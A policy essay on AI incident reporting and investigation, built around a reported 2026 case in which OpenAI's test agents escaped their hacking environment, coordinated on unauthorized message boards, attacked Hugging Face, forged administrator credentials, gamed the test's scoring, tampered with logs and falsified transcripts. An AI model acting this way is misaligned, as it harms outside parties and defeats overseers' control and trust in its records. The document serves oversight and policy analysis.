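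The two companies made the connection partly by chance. While cleaning up after the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because of its own break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating.

### Three earlier warnings at OpenAI

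OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
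- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a server until it failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the holes they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people leading the July response did not know how important the message board was. Employees in different parts of OpenAI had each seen a piece of the problem, as had happened at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

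A duty to report these events might have helped even if no official had read the reports. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and get a manager to approve the report, so the people who handled the July discovery would have been more likely to know about the May one.

### Four sets of rules

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws. The European Union combines a legal duty in its AI Act with more detailed promises in the Code of Practice. The California entries below follow the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the start date from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the codified reporting rules in its *Section 1422* (2026).

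Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definitions and thresholds as closely following those of the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the dates and penalties, and Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the deadline and recipients in the bill that legislators passed.

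| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties in 2028 | Legal duty since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of frontier models, with a similar definition | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
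| Trigger | Four types of event, three of which require harm | The same four | Closely follows the other states | Serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
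| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

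In California and New York, every company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the Code, and the fines are for breaches of the Act.

The public will see little of what developers report. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish anonymized yearly summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. EU officials must also protect confidential information. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a summary that hides which one had an incident may have to leave out most of what other developers could learn from the incident.

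New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect at the time of the Hugging Face attack in July. The EU's reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August.

### Why California's threshold was so high

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". It can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
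2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the third type of incident also requires an injury. The second type involves a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A cyberattack without meaningful human supervision can qualify, but nothing suggests that this one caused close to $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the total.

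If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first type until somebody got hurt. By then, the thieves could have used the model for months. The EU Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

The fourth type requires no harm, so it gives the best argument that OpenAI did have to report. Greenblatt writes that agents worked together for several days to trick the test's scoring software and tried to tamper with logs. They also forged administrator credentials. But three phrases in the definition leave room for doubt:

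- "Deceptive techniques" could cover forged credentials, or only active lies to the developer's staff.
- An "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" could mean any test of hacking, or only one meant to provoke deception of the developer. ExploitGym tests hacking, and OpenAI did not intend it to test whether agents would escape.
- "Materially increased catastrophic risk" has no number attached. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody told them to do, which sounds like an increase.

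*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the California officials concluded the attack did not reach the threshold. Their reading is defensible, particularly if they treat ExploitGym as a test designed to provoke this behavior. But if forging credentials and trying to alter logs during a real break-in do not count as deception, it is hard to think of a harmless event that would. New York's law uses the same four definitions, so a similar attack in 2027 would raise the same question there, with a shorter deadline.

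American reactor operators have a much lower threshold, since they must report a disabled safety system even if nobody needed it at the time.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The notification may have been voluntary, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model that drove most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

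The GPT-5.6 Sol incident weakens this argument because the model was already on the market. Agents running it executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI can answer that these agents had fewer safeguards than the version it sells, but customers and testers were using the same underlying model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a company develops from one large initial training run counts as the same model. If the internal prototype and a released model came from the same run, the prototype may fall under the Act too. OpenAI has described the prototype only as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't establish whether the two share a training run.

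The second dispute is over what makes an incident serious. The AI Act lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlike the Act, the Code lists cyberattacks separately, with a five-day reporting deadline. One can argue that OpenAI promised to report serious breaches of any kind when it signed the Code, or that the Code only sets deadlines for incidents that are already serious under the Act, and that the theft of some private code and data does not cause serious enough harm.

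Because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, the case for a duty to report is fairly good, though not certain. The Commission could settle much of the question by stating whether an unreleased model is still in "testing" when it attacks an outside company, which suffers the same damage either way.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The harm was probably small, since officials would have had to deal with some useless forms. The incident killed nobody and destroyed nothing of value, so it would not meet the harm thresholds in the American laws or the AI Act.

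Anthropic's mistake was informative because a model's actions during a test reached a real government service. The consequences depended mostly on which website the model reached. If the model had been connected to a payment system, the same failure could have let it move somebody's money. Other developers that learned of the mistake could check whether their own tests had similar connections to live systems.

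GovAI also lists agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and agents that broke into at least one major technology company. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers and the companies that agents had attacked. None came to light through a mandatory report, although several jurisdictions had reporting rules.

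### The federal response

A White House task force has demanded disclosure from AI developers and plans to set up a federal reporting process. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with voluntary practices. Australia has also made a proposal.

Voluntary practices will help most with developers that already want to disclose. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI published far more detail about the Hugging Face attack than it had to. Another company could lawfully have published only two paragraphs.

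State law could make voluntary federal reporting guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version violates California law if it fails to do so. New York has a similar provision and also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report.

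The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would set a lower reporting threshold than the states do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four types of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. Those three include unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face attack would very probably qualify.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

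GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. Most address something that happened, or could easily have gone wrong, in the Hugging Face case.

| Recommendation | How it applies to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the agents' internet access in May |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The EU's doubts about unreleased models would disappear |
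| Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI invited outside investigators, but no rule made it do so |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have known whom to call before 20 July |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators would not depend on a developer's choice to save the agents' messages |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | Staff and lawyers would have less reason to wait until they were sure |
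| Require plans for fixing failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have checked the repairs of 5 and 6 July before testing resumed |

In the American states, the priority is to cover near misses. California's definitions already apply to models that a developer uses only internally, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. Widening the law to cover training and testing would change little while three of the four triggers still required harm. In Europe, widening the law's scope matters more than covering near misses, because the Code has a category that fits a cyberattack, but the AI Act may exclude the model that carried it out.

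Reporting rules need a workable definition of *near miss*. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat an incident as any event that did or could have caused harm. That definition is fine for research, but a company's lawyers need to know which of thousands of odd agent actions could have caused harm. A more practical test would be whether an agent crossed a boundary the developer had set. Developers could report whenever an agent reaches the internet or somebody else's account without permission, takes administrator control of a system, or acts on a live service that the test should not have touched. These criteria would have covered the events of May and June at OpenAI and the visa applications.

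A boundary test would miss some dangers. A model that explains how to make a pathogen may never leave its sandbox, so dangerous answers would need a separate trigger. Developers could also avoid having to report incidents by setting few boundaries or not monitoring them. When OpenAI reviewed its agents' written reasoning after the attack, it found that the agents had increasingly probed systems beyond the task during a training run that contributed to the prototype. It could have seen this earlier with better monitoring. If the duty to report begins only when a company discovers an incident, the rules also need to require companies to monitor for incidents.

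The rules would also have to define discovery more carefully. New York's 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. For the Hugging Face attack, that was probably 20 July. If developers also had to report near misses, the 72 hours might have begun on 27 June, when the on-call staff learned about the message board. A company should not get extra time because the employee who understood the problem was junior.

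### What a safe harbor would have to protect

A safe harbor promises not to punish people for what they report. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that could receive it, so waiving it would not make developers much more candid. A waiver might do so in Europe, where fines can reach 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

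Developers probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity than about a Californian fine. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence but still let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. That would encourage reporting without preventing a victim like Hugging Face from recovering its losses. Protecting individual employees is just as important, because they decide whether a strange result reaches the legal department.

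Illinois requires AI developers to report incidents to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to seek penalties under the law. Pilots, by contrast, report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. Reporting to the attorney general may be right for serious harm, but near misses would be better reported to an office with no power to punish.

Illinois law has one useful safeguard, a required yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). When the audits begin in 2028, an auditor who compares a company's internal alarms with its reports could find incidents the company should have reported but didn't.

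### Open models and smaller companies

The state laws apply to the company that trained the model. This works when that company also runs it, as OpenAI did, but a developer may never find out what other people do with published weights. A company that only runs somebody else's model generally has no duty to report under SB 53.

The gap will matter more as open models improve. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach abilities similar to those its agents showed in July. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

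Businesses that run large numbers of agents, and the cloud companies that rent them computers, are better candidates for a reporting rule than everyone who downloads a model. Requiring reports from every downloader would be impractical, and many criminals would ignore the rule anyway. A threshold based on how many agents someone runs and what those agents can access would fit this danger better than one based on the computing power used in training.

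SB 53 also lets members of the public, including victims, report critical safety incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for doing so. Hugging Face could have described the attack there on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, even though a victim's report will often be the only one when an incident involves an open model.

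There is also a reason not to burden open models too heavily. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like hacking, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. A reporting rule that discouraged companies from publishing such models could leave the next victim with fewer tools.

Traceability has similar limits. An honest developer can label its agents' internet traffic so that a victim knows whom to call, but a criminal with an open model will remove the label, and an agent with administrator control may do the same. Labels would still have helped in a case like this one if OpenAI had applied them at a point in the network that the agents could not reach.

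### Volume, secrecy and cost

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and agents break an instruction in 1 percent of them. If the developer had to report every case, it would file 365,000 reports a year. All American reactor operators together filed 165 in 2024. Nobody would read most of the AI reports, and the important ones could go unnoticed.

Boundary triggers would greatly reduce the number of reports, especially if developers could combine repeated events with the same cause. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would then require one report instead of 1,200. Minor cases could go into the regular risk summaries that large developers must send to California and, from 2027, to New York.

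Incident reports need some secrecy, which is hard to arrange. A report may describe a flaw that other attackers could use before anyone fixes it, and a collection of reports would be valuable to spies. In July, OpenAI dealt with this by first telling the company that made the flawed software and publishing later. Reporting rules could similarly require a short notice immediately and technical details after the flaw is fixed. California requires its officials to let only people with a specific need see reports about internal use.

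Too much secrecy defeats the purpose of incident reporting. AI developers have the beginnings of a private channel for warnings, like the one INPO runs for nuclear plants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It also found that how the companies use the agreement was unclear. A regulator could require developers to share the lessons of each serious incident through this channel, then ask the other developers what they had changed in response.

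The direct cost to a large developer would be small. If it wrote 100 reports a year and each took 40 hours, it would need about two full-time employees for the work. The same work would be a serious burden for a young company with twenty staff, which is a good reason to give smaller firms a shorter form and fewer kinds of incidents to report. Overlapping rules add to the expense, because one incident may require reports to three states and the EU, each with its own deadline. A common form would remove much of the duplication.

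Governments have the more difficult expense, which is hiring engineers who can interpret the reports. An emergency management agency knows about floods and wildfires, and a financial regulator knows about banks, but either would need engineers to read a report like OpenAI's from May and understand why a message board mattered. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its office, so it can pay such engineers without waiting for the legislature to fund them.

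## Independent investigation after a serious failure

Incident reports rarely explain why something went wrong. A regulator can investigate, but it may struggle to conclude that its own decisions helped cause the failure.

In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out over Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recommended changes to the door's lock and new vents to protect the floor. The aviation regulator, the FAA, could have ordered these changes, but its head accepted the manufacturer's promise to improve the lock voluntarily. In March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew out near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

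The NTSB was then part of the Department of Transportation, as the FAA still is. Later in 1974, Congress voted to make the NTSB a separate agency so that it could criticize the department freely.

The NTSB still needs the freedom to criticize regulators. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the board partly blamed the FAA for the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, because the FAA had not carried out earlier recommendations. In 2023, air traffic staff had also proposed reducing the number of arrivals, but the proposal never reached the right managers at the FAA.

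### How the NTSB investigates

The law requires the board to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States. A major investigation usually takes one to two years:

1. Investigators secure the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can enter the site, copy records and test parts. If someone refuses to hand over documents or testify, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.
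2. The board admits companies with useful expertise as parties, such as the airline and the engine maker. Their engineers work in groups led by NTSB staff. Lawyers and insurers may not take part.
3. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff analyze the evidence and write the report. The FAA takes part in the fact-finding but has no say in determining the cause.
4. The board's members vote on the probable cause and on recommendations, which they publish. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal.

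The investigators' report explains what caused the accident, without deciding who was legally at fault. Nobody may use it as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can use the facts the investigators collected. These limits make it easier for a company's engineers to speak openly.

Party status also gives the board some leverage. In 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737, Boeing discussed unpublished details of the investigation with journalists, so the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information.

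### How many recommendations are adopted

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has made more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it closed 67 with an acceptable response and 9 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of 88 percent. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives a rate of almost 82 percent for the first 12,100.

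The 88 percent figure excludes recommendations that are still open, which may include many of the hardest ones. Some regulators do far worse. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism center's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 safety recommendations.

Even successful recommendations can take decades to carry out. Around 1970, the NTSB began calling for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

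The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. Six months after it published 50 recommendations on the Reagan National collision, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the problems, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board's independence has limits. The board relies on companies that may be sued over the accidents it investigates, and a 1999 RAND study warned that this creates conflicts of interest. In May 2025, President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term.

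### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. This was the closest thing to an NTSB investigation of an AI failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

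| Feature | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The law or the board | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The board | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
| Access to evidence | Legal power to take wreckage and demand records | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply |
| Company experts | Work under NTSB staff, with no role in the analysis | Nine researchers answered questions, and OpenAI commented on drafts |
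| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free model use |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site within four weeks |
| Publication | The board decides, within legal limits | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Use in lawsuits | Barred for the board's report | No special protection |
| Recommendations | Public, and some require an answer | Not among the seven questions |

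OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from its last week. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

The outside investigation left out most of what the NTSB would ask about an organization. OpenAI's staff had missed three warnings before the attack, and the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI. The company published its own report the same day as the outside investigators, who had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

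OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. To test whether these were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack, but only three of those came from agents whose transcripts they could find. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity.

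OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and provided most of the remaining transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), Greenblatt wrote that the fuller data greatly changed the team's understanding of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI was free to refuse the third visit, and if it had, the public would have a less accurate account.

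The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and restricted access to it.

### More evidence than people could read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person about 36 years to read full-time.

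The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data for one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

It was also too ready to accept the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not clearly describe this as deceptive. When the investigators had the case reviewed again, the second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the plan. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

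The investigators also could not fully trust the transcripts, because agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of them. METR describes all the cases it found as small, obvious tests, but more skillful alterations would have been harder to spot. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

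A larger team could check more of this by hand. If 5 percent of the transcripts contained a serious alteration that a careful reader would recognize, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 50 hours per transcript, ten people could read the sample in two months.

### A good precedent or too narrow

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to copy the answers, as was commonly believed.

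The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this conflict of interest had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions.

Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company chose both the investigators and what they could see. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. Cotra argued that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering for outside investigations.

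The narrow scope soon became a problem. The investigators' terms had excluded the question of whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

METR had asked for much more the day before it agreed to those terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal for developers to systematically log their agents' misbehavior and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask whether a particular part of the model's training had rewarded the behavior, whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether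 the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could also remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, after a shorter one to establish the basic facts. At OpenAI, METR's team could interview staff and had most of the transcripts, but it could run only one of the two models and did not study how either was trained.

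European law does not fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must investigate their own incidents, but no specific rule requires providers of AI systems to report what they find.

American officials have mostly treated the attack as a possible violation of the law. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and suggested that it might have broken consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions before a planned subcommittee investigation. Such inquiries can compel answers, but they also give employees a reason to consult a lawyer before explaining what went wrong.

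### What an AI investigation board would need

The United States has tried a board of this kind for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. Its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time, and it had no subpoena power. It wrote a tough report on a hack of Microsoft, which had cooperated. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

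In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by law would be harder to abolish than one created by executive order, but it would still need several things that the METR team lacked.

The board would need triggers for investigation that do not depend on an invitation. An investigation could start automatically when an agent breaks into an outside company, someone steals a leading model's weights, or someone dies. The board would have to choose which near misses to investigate, since a single METR report from earlier in 2026 documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions.

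Developers would have to preserve evidence before anyone asked for it. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about three weeks after the attack, and much of the evidence could have disappeared by then. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping logs of what agents did, documentation of the system and information about the tools they used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes collecting evidence in order of how quickly it disappears. An agent's temporary files may last only minutes, while a model's weights can be stored for years.

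Data can easily be lost even when an aircraft carries a recorder. In the Alaska Airlines case, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the blowout before anyone switched it off. AI developers need to keep their logs from being overwritten and store them where agents can't change them.

The developer, a business using its model and an outside investigator can reach different conclusions about the same incident because each has access to different evidence. Subpoena power would let the board obtain the developer's evidence. Lawmakers could keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits, as they do the NTSB's.

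A secure facility would let investigators run a dangerous model offline, and it would protect the developer's secrets. The board would also have to be careful about what it published. In May 2026 the NTSB suspended public access to its investigation files after people used AI to reconstruct protected cockpit audio from a published image of the sound, according to OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026).

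People disagree about whether the board should also be able to order changes. Ortega would give one agency the power to demand information and to make developers improve their safety measures. That would avoid a long list of ignored recommendations like the rail regulator's. But if the agency's orders contributed to an accident, it would have to investigate itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) also warns that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicize them. It would be safer to keep the board separate and set a fixed date by which the regulator must either adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

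Finding staff may be the hardest part. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its infancy, so the board could not simply hire experienced investigators as the NTSB does. But it could start small, perhaps with a few major cases. The NTSB, which handles well over a thousand accidents a year, requested $145 million and 445 full-time staff in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

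AI analysis would be expensive. The METR team used about $400,000 of model time in six days. At that rate, six months of working days would cost about $8 million. The board should pay for this itself and use several companies' models, so that it does not depend on a model from the company it is investigating.

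## Checkpoints before a dangerous step

A checkpoint is meant to catch a problem before anyone takes the dangerous step. Before a new reactor starts up, for example, workers seal its containment, pump in air until the pressure is as high as it would be in a bad accident, and measure how much leaks out. At many plants the limit is 0.1 percent of the air per day.

This is a good checkpoint for several reasons. Engineers set the limit years before the test, so nobody can choose it to fit the result. The plant can fail the test, as it would if the gauge showed 0.2 percent, and the NRC can then refuse to let the reactor start. The operator also has to show that the building is tight, which matters most when evidence is missing. If the gauge breaks halfway through, the reactor stays shut down until somebody repeats the test.

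The crew of the Deepwater Horizon ran a pressure test, but no regulation defined what counted as a pass, and they attributed a bad reading to a harmless cause.

### The stages of reactor licensing

Nearly all American reactors now running needed a construction permit and later an operating license. The first three rows below draw on the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, and the last two describe ordinary start-up practice.

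| Stage | What the company must show | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Earthquakes, floods, nearby population and emergency planning allow a reactor of this size | Everything. If it does early groundwork and the NRC refuses the permit, it must restore the site |
| Construction | The preliminary design can meet the safety rules | It can abandon the building, but not recover the money |
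| Fuel loading | The final design, procedures and emergency plans meet the rules, and the equipment works | Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, so workers can take it out again |
| First criticality, when the chain reaction first sustains itself | The control rods and instruments behave as predicted | Operators can stop the reaction, but the fuel and the vessel are now radioactive |
| Rising power | At each level, temperatures, flows and the response to sudden shutdowns match predictions | Operators can reduce power, but the fuel produces more decay heat the longer and harder it has run |

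The order lets a company collect evidence while the possible loss is still small. The NRC often limited a new plant to 5 percent of full power at first. In a large reactor, that is about 200 megawatts of heat. Decay heat just after shutdown is then at most about 13 megawatts, compared with about 260 after a long run at full power. If a pump turns out to be weaker than its designers thought, operators have much more time to respond.

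The financial loss comes earlier. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, about 100 American plants started the process and never completed it, for various reasons. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and ran brief tests at up to 5 percent power, but it never opened because state and local governments refused to take part in its evacuation plan. The tests made the plant radioactive enough that dismantling it cost about another $180 million.

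A start-up test is useful only if people complete it and draw the right lesson from it. At Three Mile Island in March 1978, just after first criticality, a loss of electrical power made the reactor's relief valve open and stay open. The plant's owner responded by installing the light that misled the operators during the accident a year later. At Chernobyl, according to Zhores Medvedev's *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990), managers declared the fourth reactor ready in December 1983 without completing a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the pumps during a blackout. The reactor exploded in 1986 while staff were attempting that test.

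### One license instead of two

Both sides disliked the timing of the second decision in the two-step process. The plant was nearly finished by then, so refusing the license would leave the owner with one that had cost billions of dollars and could not run. Owners complained that opponents could use the hearing on that decision to delay a completed plant for years.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined license, which settles nearly the whole design before construction starts. The license lists inspections, tests and analyses, and the criteria for passing each one. The NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* explains that the agency must find that the plant meets every criterion before the reactor may operate. Between 210 and 285 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC also offers the public a very narrow chance to request a hearing on whether the plant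 meets the criteria.

The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its combined license in February 2012. On 3 August 2022, the NRC found that the reactor had met all the acceptance criteria, according to the agency's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*.

Fixing the conditions before construction begins makes them hard to relax later, when a refusal would be expensive. But the conditions can cover only problems foreseen when they were written. Companies can also have a site or a standard design approved in advance, and later license hearings may not reopen those questions. The NRC can still order a change to an approved design if necessary for adequate protection of the public.

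In 2026 the agency added a third, optional route. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive and more adaptable to designs other than conventional water-cooled reactors.

### The July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed changing almost every stage of this process at once, in a 553-page draft containing 17 sets of changes. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that officials expect the proposal to save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The final rule was expected in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), though Nieh had also mentioned early 2027.

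Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* gives the most detail. Five of the changes directly affect checkpoints:

- **Earlier building.** Companies could build parts that don't affect safety before they have a license, and begin some components once the NRC has accepted their application for review.
- **Fewer approvals for changes.** Operators could use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change to the plant adds no more than a minimal risk, and then make it without asking the NRC first.
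- **Credible events.** Safety assessments would concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", with thresholds based on data.
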